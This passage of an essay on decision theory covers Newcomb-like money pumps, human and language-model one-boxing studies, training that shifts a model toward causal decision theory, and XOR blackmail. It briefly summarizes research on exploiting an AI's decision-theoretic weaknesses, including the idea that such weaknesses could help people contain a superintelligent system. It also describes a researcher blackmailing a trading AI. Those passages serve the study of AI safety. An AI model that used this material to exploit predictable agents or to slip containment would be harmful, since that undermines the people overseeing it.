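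If 85 per cent of participants one-boxed, a predictor could reach 73 per cent accuracy by forecasting one-boxing for a random 83 per cent of them. A predictor who was right about 78 per cent of the one-boxers and 45 per cent of the two-boxers would have the same overall accuracy. With that second predictor, one-boxers would be 23 percentage points more likely than two-boxers to get the million, which is far more than an evidential maximizer needs to prefer one-boxing.

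Lopsided results like these are common. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* lists three earlier results alongside its own two studies. In 1974, readers of *Scientific American* sent in their choices after an article about the problem. MacCrimmon and Larson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and Shafir and Tversky ran another in 1992. The last column shows how often a predictor that always forecast the more common choice would have been right.

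| Participants | Number | One-boxed | Accuracy of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 74% |
| Controlled study, 1979 | 19 | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Controlled study, 1992 | 40 | 65% | 65% |
| Online, first study | 99 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Online, second study | 92 | 33.7% | 66.3% |

The two online studies used almost the same story, with $1,000 on offer and a possible $1,000,000 already in the bank. The second added a sentence saying the machine had collected its information before the show. It also asked four comprehension questions instead of two, which made participants work out what they would get if the machine was wrong. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests the extra questions mattered more than the extra sentence, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained where the prediction came from and most of their participants still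 one-boxed. The two studies recruited from different websites, and each excluded about 70 per cent of its participants, mostly for failing checks on attention or comprehension.

A predictor who learned from the first study to always predict one-boxing would have been right about only a third of the people in the second. So a high success rate from predicting what most people do may drop if the wording changes.

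### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is a better test, because a predictor gains very little by guessing the most common throw. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the game resembles the Adversarial Offer, since a player does badly if his opponent predicts his choice. They cite an online program that predicts a player's next throw from his past throws and from data on other players. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost, which is 61.7 per cent (1.61/2.61) of the rounds that weren't draws.

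Suppose such a program offers a bet on each round. The player gets $6 if he wins, pays $5 if he loses, and may decline to play. Let x, y and z be his probabilities that the program will throw rock, paper and scissors. By the causal formula, his throws are worth:

Rock: 6z − 5y

Paper: 6x − 5z

Scissors: 6y − 5x

These three values add up to x + y + z, which is 1, so at least one throw is worth a third of a dollar or more. A causal maximizer therefore always plays, however often the program beats people like him. If the program wins a share w of the rounds that aren't draws, it makes money when 5w > 6(1 − w), or when w is above 6/11, about 54.5 per cent. A player who loses 40 per cent of rounds, wins 30 per cent and draws the rest loses $0.20 a round on average.

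The $6 prize is larger than it needs to be. A causal maximizer plays whenever he stands to win more than he stands to lose, so a $5.10 prize against a $5 loss would be enough, and the program would then need to win only 50.5 per cent of the decided rounds to profit.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, tested a program on 52 students who were paid according to their results. Each student played 300 rounds. The main version combined five simple models that predicted the player's next throw, each using a different number of the player's previous throws, from one to five. In each round, the program used the model that had scored best over the previous five rounds. It beat more than 95 per cent of the students, and on average it won about 37 more rounds than it lost. Against its easiest opponent, it won 198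 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47.

The table applies the $6 and $5 stakes to these records. The average for the students assumes that a third of the rounds were draws.

| Program | Share of decided rounds won | Average take per decided round |
|---|---|---|
| Always throws paper against the students | 52.3% | −$0.24 |
| Break-even | 54.5% | $0 |
| Five-model program, average student | 59% | $0.52 |
| Online program, to October 2020 | 61.7% | $0.79 |
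| Five-model program, easiest opponent | 80.8% | $2.89 |

The first row shows that the base rate helps only a little here. The students threw rock slightly more than a third of the time, about 107 times in 300, so a program that always threw paper would have won more rounds than it lost, but not by enough to cover the $6 prizes. The rest of the actual program's success came from following each student's own pattern.

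The program still wouldn't have profited from everyone. Of the eleven students who played a version with ten models, three lost by 10 rounds or fewer, and at these stakes the program has to win about 18 more rounds than it loses to break even.

Under the same assumption about draws, the program correctly predicted only about 40 per cent of throws, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. If the box seller could predict purchases equally well, she could offer three $1 boxes, fill every box except the one she predicted the buyer would choose, and earn up to about 9 cents per sale.

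But the program had hundreds of rounds to learn from, and it threw at random at the start because it had no history. The box seller has to predict a single purchase, so to match the program's results she would need records of the buyer's past choices, or of similar people's.

The students also could not lose money. A win earned two points, a draw one and a defeat none, and each point was worth 0.15 yuan. Being predictable cost the average student about 5.50 yuan of an expected 50, but this was a forgone gain rather than money extracted from them.

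A causal theorist might say that a player with exploitable habits isn't really following causal decision theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this defence makes the theory require players to be unpredictable, either by out-thinking the program often enough or by throwing randomly enough. A player who threw at random would gain about $0.33 a round from the $6 and $5 bet, but the causal formula gives him no reason to do so, as in the box sale.

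### An AI that made no predictions

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied what people do when they believe an AI has predicted their behavior. They ran four online studies with 1,305 participants in total, but their AI never made a real prediction.

In the first two studies, Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The instructions said that the contents were already fixed but did not give the AI's accuracy. In the control conditions, a random wheel or generator determined what went into Box B.

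Some participants in the second study first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot. It asked about the last expensive thing they had bought, then about luck and regret, and finally told them it knew what they would do next. Participants in the study also estimated how often the AI or the generator would match their choice in 100 attempts.

| Condition | One-boxed | Average estimate of accuracy |
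|---|---|---|
| First study, random wheel | 26.0% | Not asked |
| First study, AI | 41.0% | Not asked |
| Second study, random generator | 15.3% | 50.4% |
| Second study, random generator after trial draws | 15.3% | 49.7% |
| Second study, AI | 45.0% | 62.1% |
| Second study, AI after conversation | 42.0% | 62.9% |

Across the two studies, the AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39. Talking to the chatbot made no clear difference.

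With these payoffs, the break-even accuracy is two-thirds. A participant who put the AI's accuracy at 62.1 per cent, the average estimate, should have expected 0.621 × $3 = $1.86 from one box and $1 + 0.379 × $3 = $2.14 from both, so taking both boxes was better even by evidential reasoning. At that accuracy, one-boxing would have been better only if the prize were more than about $4.13. With the standard sums, one-boxing would be better by $241,000 at the same accuracy.

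Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between one-boxers' and two-boxers' estimates of the accuracy. So although the average may hide some estimates above two-thirds, these probably don't explain the one-boxing. Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxing also depends on "internal coherence", meaning how closely a person expects his final choice to match the one he anticipates making. Someone who sees no connection between the two will always prefer both boxes.

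Of several models fitted to the choices, a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning fit best, though only slightly better than a purely evidential model. Both fit clearly better than a purely causal model. But even in the evidential model, a participant who estimates the predictor's accuracy at 62 per cent is more likely to take both boxes than to take only one.

Some of the one-boxers seem to have reasoned in neither way. Three of the six whom Naito and Shirado quote tried to do the opposite of what they thought the AI would predict. They guessed that it would predict the cautious choice of both boxes, so they took only Box B. If they were right, Box B was empty and they got nothing.

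#### Why the fall in earnings ranges from 10.7 to 42.9 per cent

Naito and Shirado report that one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 per cent, compared with what participants would have earned if all had taken both boxes. The two ends of the range come from different assumptions about what the AI predicts. Across the AI conditions, 42.9 per cent of participants one-boxed.

If the AI always predicts one-boxing, Box B always holds $3. One-boxers get $3 and two-boxers get $4, so the average is $(4 − f) and the fall is f/4, or 10.7 per cent. If it always predicts two-boxing, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1, so the average is $(1 − f) and the fall is f, or 42.9 per cent. Each one-boxer gives up $1 in both cases, but that is a quarter of the $4 he could have had in the first case and all of the $1 he could have had in the second.

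These losses occur because the prediction is unrelated to the choice. With a real predictor who was right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxers would average $2.70 and two-boxers $1.30. The experiment therefore shows how much people lose by trusting a predictor who has no predictive ability, a mistake that an evidential maximizer could make but a causal maximizer could not.

#### Five rounds with feedback

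In another study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each one. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. The share who one-boxed stayed roughly constant in the first group but fell to 30.6 per cent by the last round in the second, as people found Box B empty each time.

Naito and Shirado note that this was still twice the 15.3 per cent who one-boxed with the random generator, and conclude that the AI can still influence people after repeated failures. The comparison is suggestive, but the people in the random condition came from a different study and had played only once.

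The AI's accuracy over both groups rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its forecasts never changed. In the last round, the constant forecast of two-boxing was right about 69 per cent of the time, which is above the two-thirds threshold. One-boxing still paid nothing, because the forecast was two-boxing whatever the player chose. A predictor's accuracy gives no reason to one-box unless its forecasts correlate with players' choices.

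#### Comparison with earlier one-boxing rates

The share who one-boxed, 43 per cent, is well below the 65 to 90 per cent in most earlier studies. If people reason evidentially, we would expect more of them to one-box in those earlier studies, which typically described an excellent predictor and a prize many times larger than the sure sum. But this can't be the whole explanation, because only 34 per cent one-boxed in the second online study, where the machine had made two million predictions without a mistake.

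Naito and Shirado also gave 303 people short stories without real payments. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the reader a job, and it made offers only to candidates who it predicted would not interview elsewhere. The reader must now decide whether to accept another interview. Across three such stories, people chose the equivalent of one-boxing 26.7 per cent of the time when an AI made the prediction, 36.6 per cent when a human expert did and 10.6 per cent when there was no prediction. The stories assign no money values to the outcomes, so they have no exact break-even accuracy.

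### What language models choose

Language models mostly say they would one-box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported this for the models it tested in 2025, and *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026) found the same for seven newer ones.

The second post then reduced the prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001, which raises the break-even accuracy to about 99.95 per cent. An evidential maximizer would have switched to two boxes, but only DeepSeek and Kimi did. Grok still chose one box, although it and DeepSeek had calculated that, with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, one box is worth about $991 and two boxes about $1,010. The post describes its tests as exploratory, and changes in wording altered how confident the models were.

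DTBench is a larger test, with 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, 407 of them test understanding and have correct answers, while the other 130 ask what the model would recommend.

Training can change the recommendations. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, the model Kimi K2.6 repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. With these payoffs, an evidential maximizer cooperates if the chance that both players make the same choice is above 75 per cent.

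The training scored each answer against the other answers in its group, then compared that score with the group's average. Cooperating could never score above the average and defecting could never score below it, so the training favoured defection. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way. By comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 of their answers.

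### Programs whose code the seller holds

A program may be much easier to predict than a person. If it is deterministic and the seller has its code and inputs, she can run it in advance to see which box it will take. Her accuracy is then 1, so every box she sells is empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that perfect prediction turns their basic offer into a Dutch book, so she doesn't need the Monday fee to make the buyer's loss certain.

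*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a repeated game with the same stakes as Armstrong's. Before each round, a predictor with the agent's source code works out which of two boxes the agent will choose, then puts a $1 charge in that box and $3 in the other. A causal maximizer keeps playing, for the same reason as Armstrong's player, and loses $1 each round.

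Casper suggests that even a superintelligent system could have a lasting weakness of this kind, because the weakness would rarely affect performance in ordinary situations. Some such weaknesses might help people contain the system. This assumes that the system doesn't learn from its losses, whereas the learning agents that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer describe would stop playing.

A causal theorist who says that following the theory requires being unpredictable must conclude that no deterministic program whose code the seller knows can follow it. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this conclusion unsatisfactory. They add that the same probably applies, at least in principle, to any physical agent that chooses deterministically, since someone could predict it by making an exact copy.

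Language models are usually not deterministic in practice. A reader commenting on *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* suggests that models one-box because they know others can predict them perfectly. The reply is that nearly all models run with some randomness in their output. A copy with the same weights and prompt has the same probability of each choice but may not make the same choice.

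A seller with such a copy can still profit. Suppose a model takes B1 80 per cent of the time and B2 otherwise. If she runs the copy once and uses the result as her prediction, she is right 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With a $3 prize, she makes only $0.04 per sale on average. If she runs it many times, learns that it favours B1 and always leaves that box empty, she is right 80 per cent of the time and makes $0.40 on average. A model that knew its own tendency and her rule could take B2 and profit at her expense. If the operator turns the randomness off, or the seller knows the seed that generates it, she can again predict every choice.

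## Offers that take money from evidential maximizers

Evidential maximizers turn down the box seller, but they lose money to other schemes. In the best-known one, the victim pays because paying would be good news about something he can't change. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) called it Evidential Blackmail and made the victim an AI that trades stocks. Later writers call it XOR Blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two". Yudkowsky and Soares give a household version.

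A homeowner has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She also predicts whether he would pay her $1,000 if she asked for it in a letter explaining her rule for sending it. She sends the letter only if he has termites or she predicts that he would pay, but not both.

| | She predicted that he would pay | She predicted that he would refuse |
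|---|---|---|
| He has termites | No letter | Letter |
| He has no termites | Letter | No letter |

The letter arrives, and he has to decide whether to pay.

### Why an evidential maximizer pays

Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the homeowner pays, she must have predicted it, so the letter means he has no termites and he loses only $1,000. If he refuses, the letter means he has termites and he loses $1,000,000. An evidential maximizer therefore pays.

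But paying doesn't change whether a house has termites. Suppose one house in a hundred has them, and the predictor investigates 1,000 owners who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse.

| | Owners who would pay | Owners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 10 | 10 |
| Letters sent | 990 | 10 |
| Termite damage | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Paid to the predictor | $990,000 | $0 |

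The owners who would pay end up $990 poorer on average. An evidential maximizer can correctly point out that, among people who get the letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse. This difference exists only because the sender writes to payers whose houses are sound and to refusers whose houses are infested.

A causal maximizer refuses because his payment can't affect whether he has termites. However likely he thinks termites are, paying leaves him $1,000 worse off. A follower of functional decision theory asks what would follow if his decision procedure gave a different answer. He refuses because, if his procedure recommended paying, he would be more likely to get the letter but no less likely to have termites.

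Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a causal maximizer and a functional decision theorist who have each refused to pay and found termites. Asked what would have happened if he had paid, the causal maximizer answers that he would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost another $1,000. His answer implies that an infallible predictor would have been wrong. The functional decision theorist answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent him the letter.

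### How accurate the blackmailer must be

Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor and leave the fallible one as an exercise. The thresholds below are calculations from their payoffs. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives, and p the probability that she correctly predicts the owner's response, whether or not he has termites. Once he has the letter, his probability of termites is

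If he pays: t(1 − p) / [t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p]

If he refuses: tp / [tp + (1 − t)(1 − p)]

An evidential maximizer pays when the second figure exceeds the first by more than $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001.

When t is one half, the two figures are 1 − p and p. He pays if 2p − 1 is more than 0.001, so the break-even accuracy is 0.5005, as in the standard Newcomb problem. The two problems match because, once the letter has arrived, the house is free of termites exactly if she predicted payment, just as the opaque box holds the million exactly if she predicted one-boxing.

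| Probability of termites before the letter | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50.05% |
| 10% | 50.14% |
| 1% | 51.3% |
| 0.1% | 61.8% |
| 0.01% | 91.0% |

The predictor has to be more accurate when termites are rare, because a refuser who gets the letter can then suspect that she misjudged him. Lewis's rule about average reliability still holds among people who get the letter. When the chance of termites is 1 per cent, a predictor at the threshold accuracy is right about 99.05 per cent of the recipients who pay and 1.05 per cent of those who refuse, which averages 50.05 per cent.

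She can also demand more than $1,000 if her predictions are accurate enough. If the probability of termites is 1 per cent, an evidential maximizer would pay up to about $790 at 51 per cent accuracy, $82,000 at 90 per cent and $500,000 at 99 per cent. Unlike the box seller, she never pays out a prize, so she profits whenever her victims' payments exceed the cost of her enquiries.

Soares and Fallenstein's original figures require a much better predictor. Their trading agent gives a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an AI researcher who has the agent's source code demands $100 million. The demand is two-thirds of the possible loss, so an evidential maximizer pays only if the researcher is more than about 99.8 per cent accurate. If the researcher predicts perfectly, as in their example, the maximizer has a 99.6 per cent chance of paying $100 million, although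 its expected loss from the scandal is only $600,000.

### Can the evidential maximizer protect himself?

Eells's tickle defence, which relies on self-knowledge, doesn't help against a perfect predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential maximizer pays even if he knows himself perfectly, and even if he already knows that he will pay. He avoids paying only if he is certain that he will refuse, because he then can't work out what paying would indicate. They add, following Joyce, that a theory is not much use if it gives good results only to people already convinced of the right answer by someone else.

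Their claim about self-knowledge is less secure when the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose the predictor is right 52 per cent of the time because she has noticed something about the owner's temperament. If he knows what she noticed, his choice may give him no further evidence about her prediction, in which case he keeps his money. The box seller had the same difficulty with buyers who knew their own type.

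He could also protect himself by making a binding promise, before she investigates, to refuse. Deciding to refuse is then no evidence about termites, so if the predictor is perfect and termites have a 1 per cent probability, he would pay up to $990 to bind himself. After the letter arrives, he wants to pay her. Oesterheld and Conitzer list this among the cases in which evidential decision theory is dynamically inconsistent. The inconsistency costs him money, as it did the causal maximizer who paid to avoid Tuesday's box sale, although an evidential theorist can say that he learned something in between, which the causal maximizer did not.

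Causal maximizers are vulnerable to some kinds of blackmail. In Soares and Fallenstein's companion case, a researcher releases a computer virus that will cost both her and a trading agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day. She releases it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, causal and evidential maximizers would both pay, because paying prevents the loss. If the researcher were risk-neutral and stood to lose exactly $150 million, she would need to be more than 60 per cent sure of payment before releasing the virus.

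### Wells's coin toss

Wells compared one-boxers to people lucky enough to have blue eyes. He wanted a case in which evidential maximizers end up poorer even though everyone has the same opportunities. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must take the box, but he can choose between taking it for free and paying $3,000 for it, which gets him nothing extra.

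A predictor has guessed whether an agent will pay for a box or take it for free, and she has set a light that gives a clue to both her guess and the box's contents. She turned the light on if the box held a cheque and she predicted that he would take the box for free, and off if it held an invoice and she predicted that he would pay. Otherwise, she tossed a coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before he decides, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

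With a perfect predictor, the evidential expected values after looking are:

| Light | Pays $3,000 for the box | Takes it free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidential maximizer pays for the box whichever he sees, because paying is evidence that it contains the cheque. Before looking, he knows that the box has an even chance of containing the cheque whatever he does, so he would rather take it free. He therefore pays $2,000 to avoid the light and loses $1,000 on average. A causal maximizer looks, takes the box free in either case and gains $1,000 on average.

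Wells shows that the result also holds at 99 per cent accuracy. His set-up implies that the evidential maximizer pays for the box if the predictor is right more than 96.8 per cent of the time. The threshold is high because $3,000 is close to the most the maximizer would ever pay, $3,333 against a perfect predictor. At 51 per cent accuracy, the maximizer would still pay almost $50 for the free box, and so almost $50 to avoid looking at the light.

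An evidential theorist might blame the loss on the agent's inability to bind himself to take the box for free. Wells replies that causal maximizers can't bind themselves here either and still do better, so that inability can't explain the difference. The same reply also works against causal maximizers in the opt-out version of the box sale, where neither kind of agent can bind himself and only the causal maximizer pays the $0.20.

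*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which his main claim is true. It finds four possible decision problems in his example and argues that evidential maximizers do at least as well as causal maximizers in each, usually with better opportunities. It also offers a case in which causal maximizers do worse despite equal opportunities. The dispute seems to be about how to divide the example into decision problems. However one divides it, an agent who reasons evidentially at both stages Wells describes is $2,000 poorer for having paid the fee.

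### Betting on the Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius (2007) made an earlier attempt, in *No Regrets*, to turn the "why aren't you rich?" argument against evidential maximizers. Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and knows that the Yankees win 90 per cent of them. Before each game she must bet on one team. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose her bet.

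If Mary hears that she will win her bet, betting on the Red Sox pays $2 and betting on the Yankees pays $1. If she hears that she will lose, betting on the Red Sox costs her $1 and betting on the Yankees costs her $2. As an evidential maximizer, she therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of $0.70 a game. Arntzenius's causal maximizer ignores the announcement, always bets on the Yankees, and gains an average of $0.70 a game.

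Mary switches to the Red Sox only if the announcements are very reliable. If the predictor is equally likely to be right whichever bet she makes and whichever team wins, its probability of being right must exceed about 94.6 per cent. Below that, the Yankees' record outweighs the announcement.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong set of bets. Wells explains that Arntzenius combines evidential decision theory's advice from after the announcement with the average return from before it. Before the announcement, Mary expects the Yankees bet to do better, and the theory recommends it. After the announcement, the theory recommends the Red Sox bet, and among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do better.

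Arntzenius assumes in a footnote that his causal maximizer has no beliefs about which bet he will make. Suppose instead that he expects to bet on the Yankees and then hears that he will lose. He must conclude that the Yankees will lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet by the causal formula. If he expects to bet on the Red Sox, the same news makes the Yankees the better bet. Wells shows that a causal maximizer who understands this can't count on always betting on the Yankees, so he too would pay a small fee to silence the predictor.

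Mary's losses also depend on the rule that she must bet. Suppose she could sit a game out, and the predictor told her only whether she would win or lose if she bet. She would stay out when told she would lose and bet on the Red Sox when told she would win. She would gain $2 in one game out of ten and lose nothing in the others.

### A counterexample to every decision theory

Weatherson thinks that for almost any two decision theories, each does better than the other in some cases. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes how to construct a case in which a given theory does worse than some rival. An agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes chose a target theory and put $2,000 in the opaque box only if that theory forbids taking it. The agent knows this.

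If the target theory requires taking the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If it requires taking the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If it permits either, the opaque box is empty, so followers of a rival theory that requires taking the transparent box get at least as much as the target theory's followers, and sometimes more.

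Skalse's problem is harder to dismiss as unfair than a prize for following the alphabet rule, or than the dinner Schwarz imagines, where causal decision theorists get a five-star menu and evidential ones get rotten rat meat or stale bread. Everyone faces the same boxes, and the payoff depends only on which one the agent takes. Setting up the problem requires working out what the target theory implies, but not predicting the agent.

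Skalse considers the reply that followers of different theories don't face the same problem, because an agent who knows which theory he follows draws different conclusions from his choice. This reply may succeed, but it would also rule out comparing causal and evidential maximizers who know which theory they follow in Newcomb's problem. Another reply is that the target theory is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other. But a follower of a rival theory who takes the $2,000 doesn't seem to have chosen wrongly either, so the right choice would depend on which theory the agent already accepts.

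Oesterheld and Conitzer, citing Skalse, distinguish such forgone gains from money an agent hands over when he could have walked away. A follower of the target theory who takes the transparent box forgoes $1,000 but still leaves with $1,000. If the game cost $1,500 to play, he would decline because he would know he was going to get only $1,000.

That distinction resolves Skalse's problem, but not XOR Blackmail or Wells's fee. The homeowner could throw the letter away without making termites more likely, and Wells's agent could look at the light and take the box for free.
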